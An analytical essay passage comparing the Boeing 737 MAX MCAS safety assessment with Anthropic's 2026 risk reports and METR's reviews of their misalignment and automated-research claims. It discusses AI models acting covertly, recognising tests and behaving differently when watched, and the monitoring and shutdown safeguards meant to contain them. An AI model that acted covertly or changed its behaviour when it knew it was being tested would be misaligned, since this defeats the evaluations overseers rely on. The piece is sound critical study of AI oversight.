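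The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and in some conditions they tended to push the nose up. Boeing added software called MCAS, which moved part of the tail to bring the nose down if a sensor showed that the plane was meeting the air at too steep an angle. Pilots could reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel. But if the sensor still showed a steep angle five seconds later, MCAS would push the nose down again.

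In *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) examined how Boeing had assessed MCAS. Boeing's engineers had considered what would happen if the software pushed the nose down when it shouldn't, and rated the hazard "major", which ranks below "hazardous" and "catastrophic". They assumed that pilots would readily recognise the movement, counter it without exceptional skill or strength, act immediately to relieve the force on the controls, and follow a memorised procedure. Boeing made the same assumptions for all its aircraft, and Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) guidance allowed this.

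The engineers tested the hazard with pilots in a simulator, but they moved the tail directly and didn't simulate the faulty sensor that might cause the movement. In both crashes, the faulty sensor also made the captain's control column shake, which warns of a stall, and set off alerts that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. The crews had to work out which of several alarms to deal with first, whereas the pilots in the simulator had only one problem to recognise.

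Three crews faced the fault. The first, flying the Indonesian plane on the flight before its crash, countered the nose-down movement several times before noticing that the plane was adjusting itself. They then switched off the electric controls and adjusted the tail by hand for the rest of the flight. The next crew countered the movement more than 20 times in about six minutes before losing control. The Ethiopian crew apparently used the cut-off switches, but the plane was still pulling nose-down, and power seems to have been on again shortly before the crash. The NTSB concluded that the pilots responded differently on each flight and that none of the responses matched Boeing's assumptions.

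An assumption like this can greatly change the risk without changing the list of failures. Suppose a fault occurs once in a million flights. If pilots save the plane 99.9% of the time, the fault will cause one crash in a billion flights. If they save it 90% of the time, the fault will cause one crash in ten million flights, a hundred times as many.

The NTSB wrote its report while the accident investigations were still under way, and said it had not analysed what the pilots did. The report therefore can't show how much of the blame belongs to the assumptions, but it is strong evidence that Boeing had not properly tested them. There was an earlier warning in 2002, when a joint study by the FAA and the industry found that no methods existed for estimating how likely human error was with a particular design, and that the other methods in use were not "very satisfactory".

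The NTSB made seven recommendations to the FAA. It asked the FAA to have Boeing reassess the 737 MAX, taking into account all the alerts a fault could set off, and to have makers of other airliners do the same. It also asked the FAA to alert foreign regulators, develop better ways to test assumptions about pilots, and write those tests into its rules. The last two recommendations were to set standards for cockpit systems that help pilots see what to do first, and then to require such systems.

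Failure-first methods can therefore hide optimism, as backcasting does. Boeing's engineers began with a malfunction, but their rating assumed that the response would go well. An AI company makes a similar assumption if it rates a dangerous model as a manageable risk because its staff would shut the model down. It could test that assumption with an unannounced drill, perhaps the day before a product launch, in which staff must handle the alarm along with everything else the fault would set off.

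### Anthropic's risk reports

In October 2025, Anthropic began publishing assessments of how its own models could cause a catastrophe. The first, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), examined whether models acting on their own could substantially contribute to a later catastrophe, and rated this risk "very low, but not fully negligible". When Anthropic rewrote its safety policy in February 2026, it required regular risk reports.

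In each report, the company describes its threat models, which are specific ways its AI models could do harm. It then sets out the safeguards, estimates the overall risk, and explains whether the benefits justify it. The August 2026 report is 186 pages long and covers models up to 15 July. Its threat models are misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* points out that these do not cover every possible danger.

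Anthropic rated the risk from misalignment "low". In Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), eight claims support that conclusion. In simpler words, they are:

1. The models are unlikely to be very good at acting covertly.
2. The misalignment that Anthropic already knows about is unlikely to do much harm.
3. Severe misalignment that is present in all situations, and that Anthropic has missed, is very unlikely.
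4. Severe misalignment that appears only in some situations, and that Anthropic has missed, is unlikely to do much harm.
5. Safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe from the misalignment in claims 2 and 4.
6. Safeguards would be somewhat likely to prevent one from the misalignment in claim 3.
7. Anthropic has considered enough ways for things to go wrong.
8. The risk that somebody deliberately makes a model misaligned is low.

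The eight-condition plan discussed earlier fails if any condition is false. Anthropic's argument is sturdier because a catastrophe generally requires several things to go wrong together. Suppose there is a 2% chance that a model can cause a catastrophe, a 10% chance that a model with that ability is misaligned in a way that would lead it to do so, and a 20% chance that the safeguards fail if both are true. Multiplying these invented figures gives a risk of 0.04%.

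But if the next model is 80% likely to be able to cause a catastrophe and nothing else changes, the risk rises 40-fold, to 1.6%. Anyone relying on the low figure needs to know which of the three numbers kept it low.

Anthropic lists several ways it could be wrong. The models might be better at acting covertly than it believes, and their abilities or tendencies might change suddenly as they grow. They might also recognise tests more often than it thinks. That last possibility could be a shared cause of error in claims 1 and 3, because Anthropic uses tests to judge both what its models can do and how they behave, and the results could mislead if models act differently when they know they are being tested.

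The seventh claim is the hardest to support, because researchers can test a model for an ability they have thought of but have no comparable test for a danger they haven't. Anthropic spends about two pages on it, compared with nine on the first and twelve on the third, though length is a poor measure of quality. The hospital teams could have missed fewer failures by checking their work against past incidents. Anthropic has past incidents too, and Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* lists several that the company disclosed in August, such as training a model directly on misaligned behaviour during a production run. For each incident, someone outside the team could check whether the previous report had listed anything like it.

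### METR's review of the misalignment claims

METR, the nonprofit that first proposed policies like Anthropic's, reviewed this part of the report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) said their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low. But they thought it was low mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of safeguards or training the models to behave well. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

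In terms of the invented calculation, METR was saying that the rating was low mainly because of the 2%. Anthropic's engineers are trying to raise that same figure, because a more capable model is a better product. A low rating that depends on limited capabilities has to be justified again for every new model.

Anthropic allows for this in its safety policy. It says an early argument for safety may rely heavily on what models cannot do, and that developers will need more evidence as the risk becomes harder to rule out. That evidence would probably include restrictions and monitoring inside the company, as well as signs that the models aren't inclined to deceive or sabotage. METR criticized this second kind of evidence as still weak in August, though the argument didn't yet have to depend mostly on it.

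METR's review also has limits. Jurkovic and colleagues call it relatively lightweight, and they based it solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. METR could go further when it reviewed an earlier report on Claude Opus 4.6, for which Anthropic answered more than two dozen of its questions, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026). Anthropic could have vetoed the October review or removed parts of it, but it removed nothing, and METR made only minor changes after Anthropic commented. Anthropic has since announced that it will give independent evaluators more access, and METR expects to conduct later reviews on different terms.

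### How fast AI was speeding up research

METR's reviews of another threat model, automated research, show how a gap in a list can become important within months. In its February 2026 report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research. METR (2026) agreed in May, but mainly because of evidence that appeared later, including its own tests of the model. It found Anthropic's evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR thought the sample was too small and the questions too coarse, and noticed that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no".

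METR also pointed out that the argument overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research well before it could do all the work by itself, which could also be dangerous. Someone who lists "AI replaces the researchers" as a failure can correctly judge it to be far off and still miss the danger of researchers working much faster with AI.

Anthropic gave METR extensive private data, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought AI's help with the research probably accounted for most of the increase. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) contrasts the finding with Amodei's appeals to slow down.

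On the same day, METR also published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). The reviewers agreed that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But they concluded that the August report had understated how much research was speeding up, and they thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

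The threshold covers a doubling in the pace of AI progress, whether Anthropic has already observed it or only expects it. Five days after METR's findings appeared, Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold. It said it based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. Anthropic therefore accepted that the warning applied, but the statement does not settle whether it should have given the warning in August.

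Outsiders can't easily settle that question. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to protect confidential information that could help other developers move faster. This is a reasonable concern if a faster race is itself one of the dangers. But removing the evidence means readers have to trust METR's interpretation, and METR reports that its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about how to interpret much of it.

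### Linking failures to a schedule

A risk report covers dangers from a company's current models, and the company could keep those risks low for years without learning how to make a much more capable system safe. Similarly, the hospital teams could make vancomycin safer to give, but nothing in FMEA would have led them to ask whether the patient needed it.

A long list can also draw effort away from the conditions that matter most. Suppose a safety team lists ten harms, each with a 0.1% chance of happening, and one condition, having enough trained inspectors, with a 30% chance of not being met. If the team divides its time equally, the condition gets one eleventh of the time, though it accounts for about 97% of the expected number of failures. Equal time would make sense only if the ten harms were far worse or much easier to prevent. Teams that score the items on their lists can divide their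 time better, but only if they remember to list the condition.

Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap, a separate document, sets public goals for future work on security, alignment, safeguards and policy, which the company says are not hard commitments. Readers could use the roadmap alongside the risk report. For each claim in the report that depends on a model's limits, Anthropic could state which new ability would make the claim false and which roadmap goal has to be finished by the time a model has that ability.

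Such a schedule would also show how faster research affects the plan. Suppose Anthropic expects a model that is good at acting covertly in 24 months, and needs 18 months to build safeguards that would hold against it. The safeguards will be ready six months early. If AI progress doubles in speed, the model will arrive in 12 months, and the safeguards will be six months late unless work on them speeds up too.
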